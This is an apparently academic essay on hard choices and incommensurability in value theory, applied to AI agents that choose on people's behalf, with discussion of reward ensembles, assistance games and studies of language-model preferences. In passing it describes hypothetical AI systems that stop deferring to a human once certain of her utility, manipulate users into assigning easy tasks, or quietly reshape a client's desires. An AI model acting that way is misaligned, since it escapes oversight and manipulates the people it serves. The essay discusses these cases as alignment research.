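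In an unpublished paper that Broome discusses, Elson argues for a stricter conclusion:

1. The student ought not both to stay on the first day and to take the dangerous route on the second.
2. He has already stayed on the first day and cannot change that.
3. Therefore, he ought not to take the dangerous route on the second day.

Broome replies with a different case, in which both routes are definitely better than staying. The student again stays on the first day, which this time is definitely a mistake. The same argument would imply that he must not leave on the second day, although leaving is still definitely better. Broome concludes that line 1 may stop being true once the first choice is in the past. This is convincing, and it brings Broome closer to Chang, since both think the student may reconsider on the second day. They disagree about whether the student must have made a mistake on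 one of the two days.

Chang replies that spreading the error over two choices does not remove it, and that in hard cases there need not be any error. But Broome's claim is weaker than she suggests. Broome says that the student did something he ought not to have done, not that the student was irrational, and a careful person can choose the worse option when it is vague which is worse.

The table of weights shows where the two sides disagree. Even if each weight represents a permissible preference, as in Rabinowicz's model of parity, no single weight supports both choices, so the person must have moved from one permissible preference to another between making them. On the parity reading, she changed her mind, which people may do. On the vagueness reading, there was one vague standard throughout, and no way of making it precise allows both choices.

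Chang's verdict is most attractive when years pass between the choices, but by then the person's tastes and circumstances have usually changed too, and a vagueness theorist can say that the admissible weights changed with them. In Chang's own example only a moment passes, and the person has given up the bonus for nothing. She seems to have gone wrong somewhere, and the vagueness reading explains how she could have done so when neither choice looked like a mistake. This advantage is small, because a defender of parity can also say that anyone who foresees both offers should not plan to end up with B-minus. The two readings differ only about a person who did not foresee the second offer, and it is much less obvious that she made a mistake.

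## May an AI fill the gaps, on each reading?

The choosers discussed so far were people deciding for themselves, but people now leave many choices to AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how these programs usually handle several aims at once. The planner in a self-driving car, for example, adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the path with the best total. Like the careers adviser's scores, these totals leave no gaps, so the program works with a complete ordering whether or not anyone intended it to.

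### A claim or a rule

A completed ranking can be a claim about value, for example that banking is a better career for someone than design. It can also be a rule for picking, under which the program takes the banking job if it has to take one and nothing else decides between them.

The same numbers can serve as a claim or as a rule. With a weight of 0.48 on creativity, for instance, banking with the bonus (B) scored 5.60 and design (D) 5.40. We can ask whether a claim is true, but we can only ask of a rule whether following it is permissible and what happens when a program follows it.

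Engineers mostly treat their weights as rules. According to Wang, they set a car's weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights are a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk. Wang also describes how Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. Each policy would automatically rank the candidates for every organ. The simulations showed which policies could be ruled out because another was better all round, but the researchers left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

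When an AI picks an option by rule, people can easily take the pick as a claim that the option is better. A jobseeker who sees banking scored at 5.60 and the alternative at 5.40 will probably conclude that banking is better for her. Programs that learn from people's past choices can make a similar mistake. Wang points out that someone who chose Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily or come to prefer it after more thought, and the choice alone does not show which. If one AI picks banking by rule for thousands of clients, and developers train another AI on those picks as evidence of what people want, the second AI will treat the first one's rule as a fact about human values.

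### If one ranking is true but unknown

If the ordering is complete and we do not know how it ranks the careers, one completion is true, so the choice of completion is not arbitrary and an AI may look for the true one. More evidence might help, such as how similar people have fared in each career. On the epistemicist version of this view, though, no amount of evidence would reveal the exact boundary, so in cases near it an AI could state the true ranking only by luck.

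Even on this reading, the best rule for choosing between two careers may not describe their values correctly. Suppose the evidence shows only that the true weight on creativity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The expected scores are then 5.5 for both D and B, and 5.25 for banking without the bonus (B-minus). If the scores measure goodness in the same units at every weight, an AI that has to choose should treat D and B as tied. But the two careers are almost certainly not equally good, because their scores are equal at only one weight in the range.

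### If any sharpening will do

On Broome's reading, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 gives one sharpening of "better", so a ranking based on any one weight, taken as a claim, is neither true nor false.

An AI may nevertheless be allowed to act on it. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Elson argues that if it is indeterminate which of two options is best, and definite that no other option is, choosing either is acceptable. If a critic said of any other option "you ought to have done that instead", the claim would not be definitely true. Elson compares this to walking past a row of men, each a millimetre taller than the last, and saying whether each is tall. The answer has to change somewhere among the borderline cases, and it would be unfair to criticise the speaker for changing it at one borderline man rather than the next.

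Others are less permissive. Elson mentions Rinard's view that each option is only indeterminately permissible, and Broome thinks permissibility comes in degrees. On all these views, the AI does nothing definitely wrong. But if Broome is right, some weights are safer than others. An AI with a weight of 0.59 would choose design over a banking job that was better at almost every other admissible weight. That is close to a definite mistake, and a weight so near the edge may not be clearly admissible. A developer therefore has some reason to use a weight near the middle of the range, but no reason to prefer 0.49 to 0.51.

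An AI should not fill gaps by just any standard, as Herlitz shows with three wines. A Chablis is slightly more enjoyable than a Pinot Grigio, and there is a gap between a Bordeaux and each of them. Suppose we fill the gaps by preferring the wine with the greener production, and that the Pinot Grigio is the greenest, followed by the Bordeaux and then the Chablis. The Pinot Grigio then ranks above the Bordeaux, and the Bordeaux above the Chablis, but the Chablis still ranks above the Pinot Grigio because it is more enjoyable, so the result is a cycle.

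We could try to avoid the cycle by first discarding any wine that is less enjoyable than another and then choosing the greenest of the rest. When all three wines are available, this method discards the Pinot Grigio and selects the Bordeaux. But if the shop runs out of Chablis, no remaining wine is more enjoyable than the Pinot Grigio, so the method keeps it and selects it because it is greener. Removing the Chablis therefore makes the Bordeaux impermissible, which violates a widely accepted requirement of rationality, that an option permissible in a larger set remains permissible in any smaller set that contains it.

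Herlitz's solution is to accept only tie-breakers that make the original standard more precise. A rule that ranks light, refreshing wines above rich ones would put both white wines above the Bordeaux, and the opposite rule would put both below it. Neither rule produces a cycle. For careers, a fixed weight on creativity is a suitable tie-breaker, but "choose the employer that replies first" is not.

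The AI also has to keep the same sharpening from one choice to the next, or it can end up with something worse than it could have had. Broome thinks that a person's first choice does not bind her second, but he has in mind someone who reconsiders and comes to regret the first. An AI that switches to a different weight has not reconsidered anything, so it has no grounds for treating its earlier choice as a mistake.

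### If no ranking is true

If D and B are incomparable or on a par, every completion is false as a description, because it ranks one above the other or makes them equal. More data or a better method of estimating the weights would not make it true.

An AI can still choose without a complete ranking by discarding B-minus whenever B is available and then taking one of the two maximal options. Raz and Sen hold that choosing a maximal option is permissible. Herlitz thinks such a choice seems less justified than choosing an option that is at least as good as every alternative, and may not be justified enough. Chang holds that no choice between incomparable options is justified, but that would count as much against a person choosing for herself as against an AI.

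A better reason to hesitate before leaving the last step to an AI is that its greater knowledge gives it no special claim to choose among incomparable options. Elson illustrates Raz's picture of agency with the example of ordering a takeaway. Reason may rule out all but five restaurants, and the will then chooses one of them. An AI may be much better than its user at ruling out restaurants, because there are facts about them to get right. Once only incomparable options remain, there are no such facts left. The user may still be happy to let the AI choose, but that would only save her trouble and wouldn't get her a better answer.

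Rabinowicz suspects strict incomparability in the special case where one of two parents must die. A fixed ranking that always spared fathers would reflect a preference that nobody is permitted to have, so a coin toss seems less objectionable here than a consistent rule.

### Whose commitment counts?

Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can fill the gap by committing to one of them. Such a commitment creates a reason only for the person who makes it, so neither an AI's commitment to banking, if an AI can make one, nor its developer's would give the AI's client a reason to become a banker.

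The AI can still drift on its client's behalf by picking a job for the reasons that already favour that job. But it first needs to know whether she has committed herself, since a strong enough commitment would leave no gap to fill. She could also agree in advance to accept the AI's choice. Like a promise, that agreement would give her a reason to accept the choice, but it would not make the chosen job a better career than the other.

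Elson doubts that the apparent need to keep deliberating in hard cases shows that people create reasons by an act of will. He explores the alternative that our reasons come from our desires, and that gaps arise when the relative strength of some desires is indeterminate. On this view, people can fill a gap indirectly by changing what they want. If it is indeterminate which of two options someone has most reason to choose, Elson thinks she may see either a therapist who would strengthen her desire for the first or one who would strengthen her desire for the second.

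On this view, too, it is the client's own desires that matter, but an AI could influence them. If it recommends banking every day, the client may come to care more about money, until banking really is better for her. The AI's ranking would then be true only because the AI had made it true. Even if she may reshape her own desires in this way, it hardly follows that an AI may do it without telling her.

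The table sets out what each reading implies.

| Reading | Is the completed ranking true? | May an AI act on it? | Is the choice of completion arbitrary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One completion is true, but we do not know which | Yes, as a best estimate | No |
| Vagueness | Neither true nor false | Yes, or at least it is not definitely wrong, if the AI keeps to one sharpening | Yes, among the admissible sharpenings |
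| Incomparability | False | Only as a way of picking a maximal option, if maximality is enough to justify a choice | Yes |
| Parity | False | Only as a way of picking, and only if the person's own commitments leave the gap open | Yes, unless the person commits herself |

The answers about truth follow from how each reading explains a gap, but the answers about what an AI may do and whose commitment counts are inferences. Raz, Broome, Elson, Herlitz and Chang discuss these questions for people choosing for themselves, and none of their arguments settles when someone else may choose on a person's behalf.

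### A fixed weight, a coin or a question

Suppose an AI manages job offers for a client who has accepted B. D becomes available, but taking it means giving up B permanently. Later, B-minus becomes available. The AI could follow at least three policies. It could apply one fixed weight throughout, toss a coin whenever it finds a gap, or keep the whole set of admissible weights and ask the client whenever those weights rank the offers differently.

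If the AI decides by tossing a coin, there is a one in two chance that it swaps B for D and, if it does, a one in two chance that it then swaps D for B-minus. If it keeps B, it will refuse B-minus, because B is better at every weight. The client therefore ends up with B-minus a quarter of the time. The table shows what would happen on average to a thousand clients in the same position.

| Policy | End with B | End with D | End with B-minus |
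|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.49 on creativity | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed weight of 0.51 on creativity | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A fresh coin toss at each gap | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Asking the client | Depends on the answers | Depends on the answers | Depends on the answers |

Tossing a coin is a bad policy on every reading. If the 250 clients with B-minus had kept B, they would have been better off at every admissible weight and nobody else would have been worse off. Chang's defence of people who lose something by changing direction does not justify the coin, because she is defending their freedom to determine their own lives, and a coin toss does not exercise that freedom. The coin would do no harm if all three jobs were available at once, since the AI would then toss it only between D and B. But an AI agent may make a long series of choices, and each swap across a gap can lead to another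 loss.

A fixed weight never leads to B-minus, because no single weight favours both swaps, but it sends every similar case the same way. If a developer changes the weight from 0.49 to 0.51, a thousand people become designers instead of bankers, although nothing about the careers or the clients has changed. If the clients had chosen for themselves, they would probably have divided between the two careers. No single client can complain that she got the worse job, at least if the gap is one of incomparability or parity. But the developer has decided the whole pattern by a choice that no reason supports, and in organ allocation such a choice might mean that the same kind of patient loses every time.

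If there is a true ranking that we don't know, uniformity carries a different risk, because the AI will be right in all thousand cases or wrong in all of them. The average result may be no worse than with a more varied policy, but any mistake will affect everyone.

An AI could avoid both problems by drawing a weight at random for each client and keeping it. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 were equally likely, about 500 clients would end up with B and 500 with D, and none with B-minus. But people with the same offers and the same values would get different careers by luck. A lottery may be a fair way to allocate scarce livers among patients with equally strong claims, but it is a strange way to choose a career for someone the AI could have asked.

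If the AI asks, it can still discard B-minus while B is available, and leave only the choice between B and D to the client. Asking does not guarantee that she avoids B-minus, because she may choose D and later switch to B-minus. On the vagueness reading, she would have made a mistake somewhere, while on Chang's view she need not have. Without settling that dispute, the AI can tell her that she is about to accept a job worse than one she gave up, and let her decide. If it expects her to be offered B-minus, it should also warn her before she gives up B.

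The main problem with asking is the time it takes. Wang notes that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to the driver would defeat its own purpose and could be dangerous. Elson's account of deliberation suggests when a question is worth asking. At the supermarket, he does not compare every banana, because few are bad and checking takes time. He does inspect the avocados, because they are much more likely to be spoiled, though only a little more is at stake. Similarly, an AI should consider how likely the client's answer is to change its choice and how much that choice matters. It may be worth asking her once how much she values creativity, even if it would be absurd to ask again for every job advertisement.

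### Does it matter when little is at stake?

Most of the gaps an AI meets will be trivial, and for a single trivial choice it may pick arbitrarily. Wang agrees that an arbitrary pick seems entirely appropriate for a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, though not for Sartre's student. But picking does not make the completed ranking true, so an AI that told its user Lisbon was the better destination would still be misinforming her.

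Choices that are trivial individually can also have serious effects together when they all follow the same rule. Wang cites the view that the real ethical issue with self-driving cars is how they distribute risk in ordinary driving. Passing a cyclist slightly closer to save a second may hardly matter once. But if every car of the same model uses the same weights, those weights determine how much risk all cyclists bear to save passengers time. Consulting anyone about a single overtaking manoeuvre would be pointless, but the choice of weights is not trivial.

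A related shortcut is to ignore a gap in one respect and rank the options on everything else. Katie Steele, in her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, illustrates the temptation with a cyclist choosing between two routes to work. The cyclist may compare their length, safety and scenery but ignore their effects on everyone she might meet, because she has no idea how the routes compare in that respect. Steele argues that this is safe only when the gap is minor compared with the other differences.

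She illustrates this with a simplified choice about climate policy. The options are to do nothing or to develop geoengineering, which the present generation would pay for and the next would use. The two generations count equally, so the overall score is the average of their scores. Doing nothing scores 0 for the present generation and −50 for the next, an average of −25. Geoengineering has two admissible sets of scores. The table shows three versions of the case.

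| Geoengineering: present and next generation | Overall scores for geoengineering | Compared with doing nothing (−25) |
|---|---|---|
| −100 and −500, or −100 and 40 | −300 or −30 | Worse on both sets of scores |
| −100 and −500, or −100 and 60 | −300 or −20 | A gap |
| −100 and −10, or 20 and −350 | −55 or −165 | Worse on both sets of scores |

In the first version, there is a gap in how the options compare for the next generation, but we can ignore it because doing nothing is better overall on either set of scores. In the second, geoengineering might be slightly better for the next generation than in the first, and this is enough to create a gap overall. Steele says that the gap for the next generation can "swamp" the overall evaluation. An AI that ignored the next generation would still report that doing nothing was better, which is not definitely true on this model.

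In the third version, doing nothing is definitely better overall, because whenever geoengineering is better for one generation, it is worse for the other by a larger amount. But there is a gap for each generation taken separately, so an AI that didn't consider them together might make the opposite mistake and conclude that either policy was permissible. Steele admits that such cases are unusual, and all three results depend on her assumption that we can average the scores.

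Leaving a respect out of the total has the same effect as treating the options as equal in that respect. Steele draws on Hilary Greaves's work to explain when this is reasonable. Indifference may be justified if a remote effect is just as likely to follow from one cycle route as from the other, but not if there are serious considerations on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. An AI can check which gaps are harmless by calculating the overall result on every admissible set of scores. If the same option wins each time, the AI doesn't need to ask anyone. If different options win, the AI has found a gap that its choice of scores would have hidden, however small the stakes.

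## What have philosophers and AI researchers proposed that machines do with the gaps?

An AI can leave a hard choice to its user only if it recognises that the choice is hard. Wang argues that current AI agents cannot recognise hard choices, and calls this the identification problem. A further problem, the resolution problem, is that an agent that recognised a gap could pick an option arbitrarily but could not come to prefer one through deliberation, as people often do.

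Wang counts a choice as hard when neither option is better and the two are not equal. This definition fits both Raz's reading and Chang's. Wang rejects without argument the view that we merely do not know the ranking, and leaves open whether the gaps are cases of vagueness.

### Why optimisers miss the gaps

Engineers have two basic ways to make a program pursue several aims at once. One is to add up weighted scores, which always produces a complete ordering. The other is Pareto optimisation, which discards an option if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier, and the program does not rank them.

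Wang points out that the frontier includes easy choices as well as gaps. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both on the frontier, because each provides a good that the other lacks. The frontier also doesn't distinguish gaps from ties. Someone may regard three apples and four oranges as exactly as good as one apple and seven oranges, or may find the two bundles incommensurable. Both bundles are on the frontier either way, because one has more apples and the other has more oranges.

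The careers in design (D), banking with the bonus (B) and banking without it (B-minus) illustrate both failures. Their scores are the same as before, and the weight on creativity can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. A fourth option is an unpaid design job that scores 8.1 for creativity and 0 for money, compared with 8 and 3 for D.

| Comparison | Weighted sum at 0.5 | Pareto optimisation | Every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 |
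|---|---|---|---|
| D and B | Tie | Keeps both | Gap |
| D and B-minus | D is better | Keeps both | Gap |
| B and B-minus | B is better | Keeps only B | B is better |
| D and the unpaid job | D is better | Keeps both | D is better |

The single weight hides two gaps, while Pareto optimisation leaves unranked a pair that every admissible weight ranks. A small improvement would not help Pareto optimisation, because even if D and B were exactly equal, so that a further bonus made banking better, both jobs would still be on the frontier.

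A program's uncertainty is not a reliable sign of a gap either. A program may give each of two options a probability of one half because they are tied or because it lacks information.

### Three problems for alignment

Wang describes three problems that this causes for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. The "blockage problem" is that a program with precise weights can't represent values that lack them. This differs from moral uncertainty and disagreement. Even if every expert in ethics were certain that no exact weighting of efficiency against fairness is correct, a program that used one would misrepresent what they all believe. Only a few theories, such as pure utilitarianism, avoid the problem.

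This is the most serious of the three problems, but its consequences depend on what the gaps are. If they are cases of vagueness, a program that acts on one admissible weighting misrepresents the experts' view but does nothing they would consider definitely wrong.

The "untrustworthiness problem" is that people may hesitate to rely on an agent that never finds a choice hard. If Sartre's student had easily formed a preference, we would think something was wrong with him, because his ease would suggest that he did not care enough about his mother or his country. A program's ease does not suggest this. Wang accepts that people have long relied on ordinary software that cannot recognise gaps, but adds that AI agents are often more general and less closely supervised. That is a good reason to worry about agents that settle hard choices without telling anyone, but not a reason to require that agents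 find those choices hard.

The "unreliability problem", described earlier, is that programs treat people's arbitrary picks as preferences. Surveys could offer "incommensurable" as a separate answer, but Wang doubts that most people could distinguish it from indifference or uncertainty, and thinks relying on a few trained experts would be undemocratic.

A survey can distinguish gaps from ties without using the concept, though, by slightly improving one of the options. But Messerli and Reuter's results show that this method is noisy, and it cannot distinguish gaps from uncertainty unless people can answer "I don't know".

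### An ensemble that ranks only when all its members agree

To solve the identification problem, Wang suggests building an agent from several reward models, programs that score options. This "ensemble" is based on Hájek and Rabinowicz's comparison of permissible orderings to a jury. Each model gives slightly different weights to the same objectives. If they all score the same option highest, the agent prefers it, and if they all score the options equally, it is indifferent. If the models score different options highest, the agent treats the choice as hard.

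Two models would be enough for the careers, one with a weight of 0.4 on creativity and one with 0.6. An option that scores higher than another at both weights also does so at every weight in between, so the ensemble gives the verdicts in the last column of the table. It also passes the small-improvement test, because the two models still rank D and B in opposite orders after a small pay rise in banking. Banking's score for money would have to rise from 8 to more than 10.5 before both models ranked it higher.

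That threshold depends on the range of weights. If the developers allowed weights from 0.35 to 0.65, banking would need a score above about 12.3. Wang does not say how to decide which weights are permissible, so the developers' choice of range would partly determine which comparisons count as gaps. But a range is easier to defend than a single weight, because developers who can't justify choosing 0.49 over 0.51 may still be able to justify excluding 0.1.

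The rule also needs an addition for cases like Alf and Beth, where some models would score Alf higher and the rest would score the two philosophers equally. No model would score Beth higher, so the agent should presumably choose Alf. Wang proposes the ensemble without testing it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

The ensemble could not tell parity from vagueness, or either of them from incomparability, because the same set of rankings can represent all three.

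Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, an engineering method that also considers many possible weights but assumes that one of them is correct. The difference is mainly in what the weights mean, and it would not be visible in the program's output. More data might help to identify ignorance, since models that disagree because they were trained on too few examples should move closer together when trained on more. No amount of data about people's choices would show whether the remaining disagreement was parity or vagueness.

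The developers would therefore have to build in an answer, because that answer affects whether the agent must use the same weight throughout a series of choices and which gambles it should take.

### Picking without resolving

Wang uses "resolving a hard choice" to mean forming a preference through deliberation where one had none, without learning anything new about the options. People do this by reconsidering their aims or moderating their desires. If Sartre's student had decided in this way to join the Free French, he would have changed who he was. An agent that has found a gap can easily toss a coin instead, but a coin toss would not have changed the student.

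According to Wang, no known technology lets an AI agent change its objectives in this way. Some systems can modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but they do it by procedures people designed for human purposes. Wang bases this claim on expert opinion and admits that it is hard to prove no such technology exists.

But Wang's definition of resolving a choice seems to require less than this. A system might revise its weights after considering the options and so form a preference it did not have before, even though its developers wrote the procedure for revising them. People do not choose the upbringing that taught them to deliberate either. Wang replies that people usually change their aims without serving the purposes of any higher authority. That may make people more independent than machines, but it is not obvious why resolving a hard choice requires that independence.

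Wang leaves open whether we should want machines to have this ability. An agent that changed its own objectives might adopt dangerous ones and would be harder to interpret, and some choices between values should perhaps always belong to people. But there may be cases where there is no time to ask anyone and a coin toss would be inappropriate. Randomising also breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choice. Wang argues that if we wanted to hold an AI agent accountable for a hard choice, it would have to resolve the choice itself, though most philosophers seem sceptical about holding machines accountable.

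### Should the machine stop and ask?

According to Wang, Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* (2024) that machines that share our values and choose for us should face hard choices too, and that a machine facing one should "halt its processing and await human input". She draws on Bryce Goodman's *Hard Choices and Hard Limits in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which argues that hard choices place a "hard limit" on building AI that makes decisions.

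Chang's proposal presupposes parity. She accepts that some advanced designs allow for uncertainty, incomparability and indeterminacy, but says that hard choices are a distinct phenomenon and need a new approach. But a machine that only has to stop and ask does not need to identify which kind of gap it has found. Under any of the three readings, it could use an ensemble to determine when to stop. Parity matters only when the person answers, because Chang thinks that a person's commitment can then create a new reason.

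Wang makes several criticisms of the two proposals:

- Chang does not say what kind of AI she means. Goodman is more specific but discusses only supervised learning and reinforcement learning, and he wrote before ChatGPT. Neither discusses the fact that advanced language models can say that a choice is hard and explain why.
- Chang does not explain why a machine has to recognise hard choices in the first place, since people have never required this of ordinary software. Stopping to ask may also defeat the purpose of an automatic system.
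- Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, but machines do not respond to reasons. A self-driving car may always choose to arrive later rather than risk killing a pedestrian, but in Wang's view it does not do so for a reason.
- Neither of them makes a constructive proposal.

The second criticism is right about decisions a system must make quickly, as Wang's own example of driving shows. The third is less convincing, because the reasons belong to the person the machine is choosing for. A smoke alarm can alert people when they need to leave a burning building without understanding why they should. The last criticism is too harsh on Chang, since stopping to ask is a proposal. But she does need a way to detect the gaps, and the ensemble might provide one.

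Wang also cites Roel Dobbe, Thomas Gilbert and Yonadav Mintz among those who have noticed that AI technology ignores hard choices. The subtitle of their *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes addressing normative uncertainty through "sociotechnical commitments", which suggests that the remedy must involve the people around a system as well as its software.

### When the training data force a choice

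Developers often train language models by showing people pairs of answers, asking which is better and using the results to train a reward model. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that people usually have no way to say that two answers are incomparable. They conclude that the current procedure is "flawed from the start".

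They examine the consequences in an "assistance game", in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but must learn it from her choices. The robot can act at once, do nothing or let her decide. If she always chooses what is best by her own standard, the robot never does better by avoiding her supervision. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain about her utility, it never defers to her.

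Benavoli and colleagues prove that forced choices can make a rational person look as if she makes mistakes. Suppose she cares about two things and has no fixed way to combine them. When she has to choose, she uses a weight that varies slightly from one occasion to the next. If option X leads option Y by *a* on the first value and by *b* on the second, the probability that she chooses X is approximately

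Φ( [*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*] / [*τ* × |*a* − *b*|] ),

where *t* is her average weight on the first value, *τ* is the standard deviation of that weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The top of the fraction is X's lead at her average weight. The bottom is largest when each option is much better than the other in one respect, so those are the comparisons in which her choices vary most.

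In the career example, suppose her weight on creativity averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. D leads B-minus by 5 on creativity and trails it by 4.5 on money, so she chooses D about 70% of the time. B and B-minus differ only in money, so she almost always chooses B. Yet at her average weight, D and B each lead B-minus by 0.25 overall. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will conclude that she is careless when she compares different careers. If it is also certain about that function, it will stop deferring to her, although she has made no mistakes.

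Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people select both options when neither is better, and having the robot learn several utilities instead of one. In their simulated example, a person with two utilities selects an act that scores 9.47 and 3.05 over one that scores 7.25 and 1.79, because the first is higher on both. When the alternative scores 9.1 and 8.88, she selects both acts, because each is higher on one utility. From 100 choices, their program recovered the two utilities, apart from differences that would not affect what she chose.

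The robot's payoffs are then vectors, or lists of numbers, and one action is better than another only if its vector dominates the other's. If each utility measured a separate value, such as creativity or money, this rule would leave easy comparisons unranked, as Pareto optimisation does. The utilities could instead be a person's overall scores at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and dominance would then give the same verdicts as the ensemble.

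A more serious difficulty is that the theorem of Benavoli and colleagues does not determine what the robot does next. They prove that if the person is rational, no other action dominates deferring to her, but this does not make deferring better than the alternatives. Sen's rule would let the robot choose any undominated action, which might include acting without asking. Benavoli and colleagues say that a robot in this position remains undecided and takes no action, but that is an additional rule, and Sen's is equally consistent with the theorem.

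The "non-Archimedean utilities" in their title make obeying an instruction to shut down more important than any amount of success at a task, much as Chang thinks a close friendship can be better than any amount of money. This is a strict ranking, so it leaves no gap between the two.

### Leaving the preferences incomplete

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether preferences are the right target for AI, partly because people's preferences have gaps. For example, someone may be unable to rank staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, against moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A utility function has to rank one option above the other or treat them as equal.

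They recommend representations that can leave such a pair unranked, including rewards that are vectors and utilities that are ranges of numbers. The ranges are less promising, because Chang showed that they cannot represent some plausible patterns of gaps.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as beauty or helpfulness. She then combines these evaluations into an ordering as far as she can, leaving some pairs unranked. Finally, she uses that ordering to decide. They present the model as a description of people, not a design for machines. The model does not explain why some pairs stay unranked, so it is compatible with incomparability, parity and vagueness.

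Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against completing people's preferences mainly because the result would not be faithful to those preferences. An AI with a complete ranking might steer people into the careers it ranked highest, although they had not yet formed a preference. A common objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off, as when someone swaps B for D and then D for B-minus, which is worse than B. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Thornley's reply that the agent can refuse any offer worse than an option it previously turned down. An agent that had given up B would then refuse B-minus. This rule prevents the loss without requiring a fixed weight, and Chang's point about people's freedom to change direction does not obviously count against using it in machines.

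Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a use for gaps with no counterpart in human values. A general assistant might learn to prefer easy tasks and manipulate its users into setting them. To prevent this, developers could have it rank all the outcomes possible under each fixed schedule of tasks, but not rank outcomes across different schedules. It would then have no reason to influence which tasks people gave it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into large systems. The three readings need not explain these gaps, because developers would have put them there deliberately.

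They propose aligning each AI with norms suited to its role, such as the standards of a good assistant, instead of with preferences. Wang makes three objections. The first is that they treat incommensurability as "bounded rationality", a product of people's limited powers of reasoning. This seems unfair, since they discuss those limits separately and deny that rationality requires complete preferences. The second is that developers will probably keep using preference data because it is plentiful, while the alternatives depend more on experts. The third is that the norms for a role can conflict and so create gaps of their own. A careers adviser, for example, may have to balance encouragement against candour. The third objection is right, but it only means that the norms should not have to produce a complete ranking either.

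### Do language models show gaps?

Wang thinks a language model asked to choose between two holidays is only playing the part of a decision-maker, because it has no stake in the holiday. Wang also thinks no study has shown that language models can tell incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones. A limited search for more recent work found no study that gives language models the small-improvement test directly, though several come close.

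Some studies find that a complete ranking describes models' choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the pairwise choices of seven models on four subjects, such as animals and countries. The rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect completeness for most of its models, although the position of nearly identical options affected which one they chose. But these choices are weak evidence against gaps, because a person with many gaps will still pick an option when asked, and one ranking may predict most of her picks.

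Other studies find that no single ranking fully accounts for language models' value judgments. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models trade-offs between moral values and found that their decisions often did not fit any ordinal scale. Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked models how much a person would pay for various items and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, 2026).

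*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) asked seven models to compare city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas. A mixture of several orderings predicted their answers better than one ordering with random errors. This resembles the jury model, with a different juror answering on different occasions. But a mixture of orderings does not by itself show a gap in value, because two of the four tasks were factual and have definite answers, such as which city has more people.

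The scoring of some tests also hides any gaps. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) counts answers such as "undecidable" and "incomparable" as violations of completeness. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends" to moral dilemmas and reports how often they do, but leaves these answers out of its rankings. Neither answer would clearly indicate a gap, since "Equal" describes a tie and "Depends" may express uncertainty.

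Models often choose even when they are allowed to decline. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney and let them answer "Flip a coin" or, in other versions, that both patients deserved it or were too similar to choose between. The models almost never gave these answers, whereas people often do when the considerations are closely balanced.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026; a different Wang) tested a related ability in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They told four models how someone ranked individual items, then asked which of two bundles that person preferred when the ranking did not settle it. All four almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained 20. The models rarely mentioned that this was an assumption.

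The models made different mistakes about pairs of single items. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often failed to recognise that the stated preferences left a pair unranked. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often called a pair incomparable when its ranking followed by transitivity. Offering the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini, but led Claude to choose it even when the information was sufficient. These tests concern gaps in the information a model has about someone else's preferences, not gaps in the model's own preferences. But an agent that acts for a client needs to recognise gaps in what the client has stated, and newer models may be better at this.

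*Incoherent Values?* (2026) comes closest to a small-improvement test. It used 100 "ladders", each with seven graded versions of an option. Models compared the versions with each other and with a separate statement, as someone might compare a series of banking salaries with a career in design. Their preferences mostly moved in a consistent direction along the ladder, but were strictly monotonic only 59.5% of the time on average, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. The study treats the failures as contradictions in the models' preferences. With a gap, the model would still rank each step above the last, but its comparison with the separate statement would stay unsettled over several steps.

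A direct test could use Messerli and Reuter's three comparisons, with separate answers for "equal", "neither better nor equal" and "I don't know". It should present each pair in both orders, because position affects the answers. It should also use more than one improvement, to rule out what Benavoli and colleagues call limited discernibility, where someone has a single utility function but cannot detect differences below a certain size. Two successive improvements, each large enough to detect, would always settle such a comparison. In the career example, however, banking's score for money could rise from 8 to 10 in half-point steps, and the comparison with design would still be a gap. If a model's answers followed this pattern, they would not fit a tie or a simple failure to detect small differences, but they might still only reflect how people write about hard choices.
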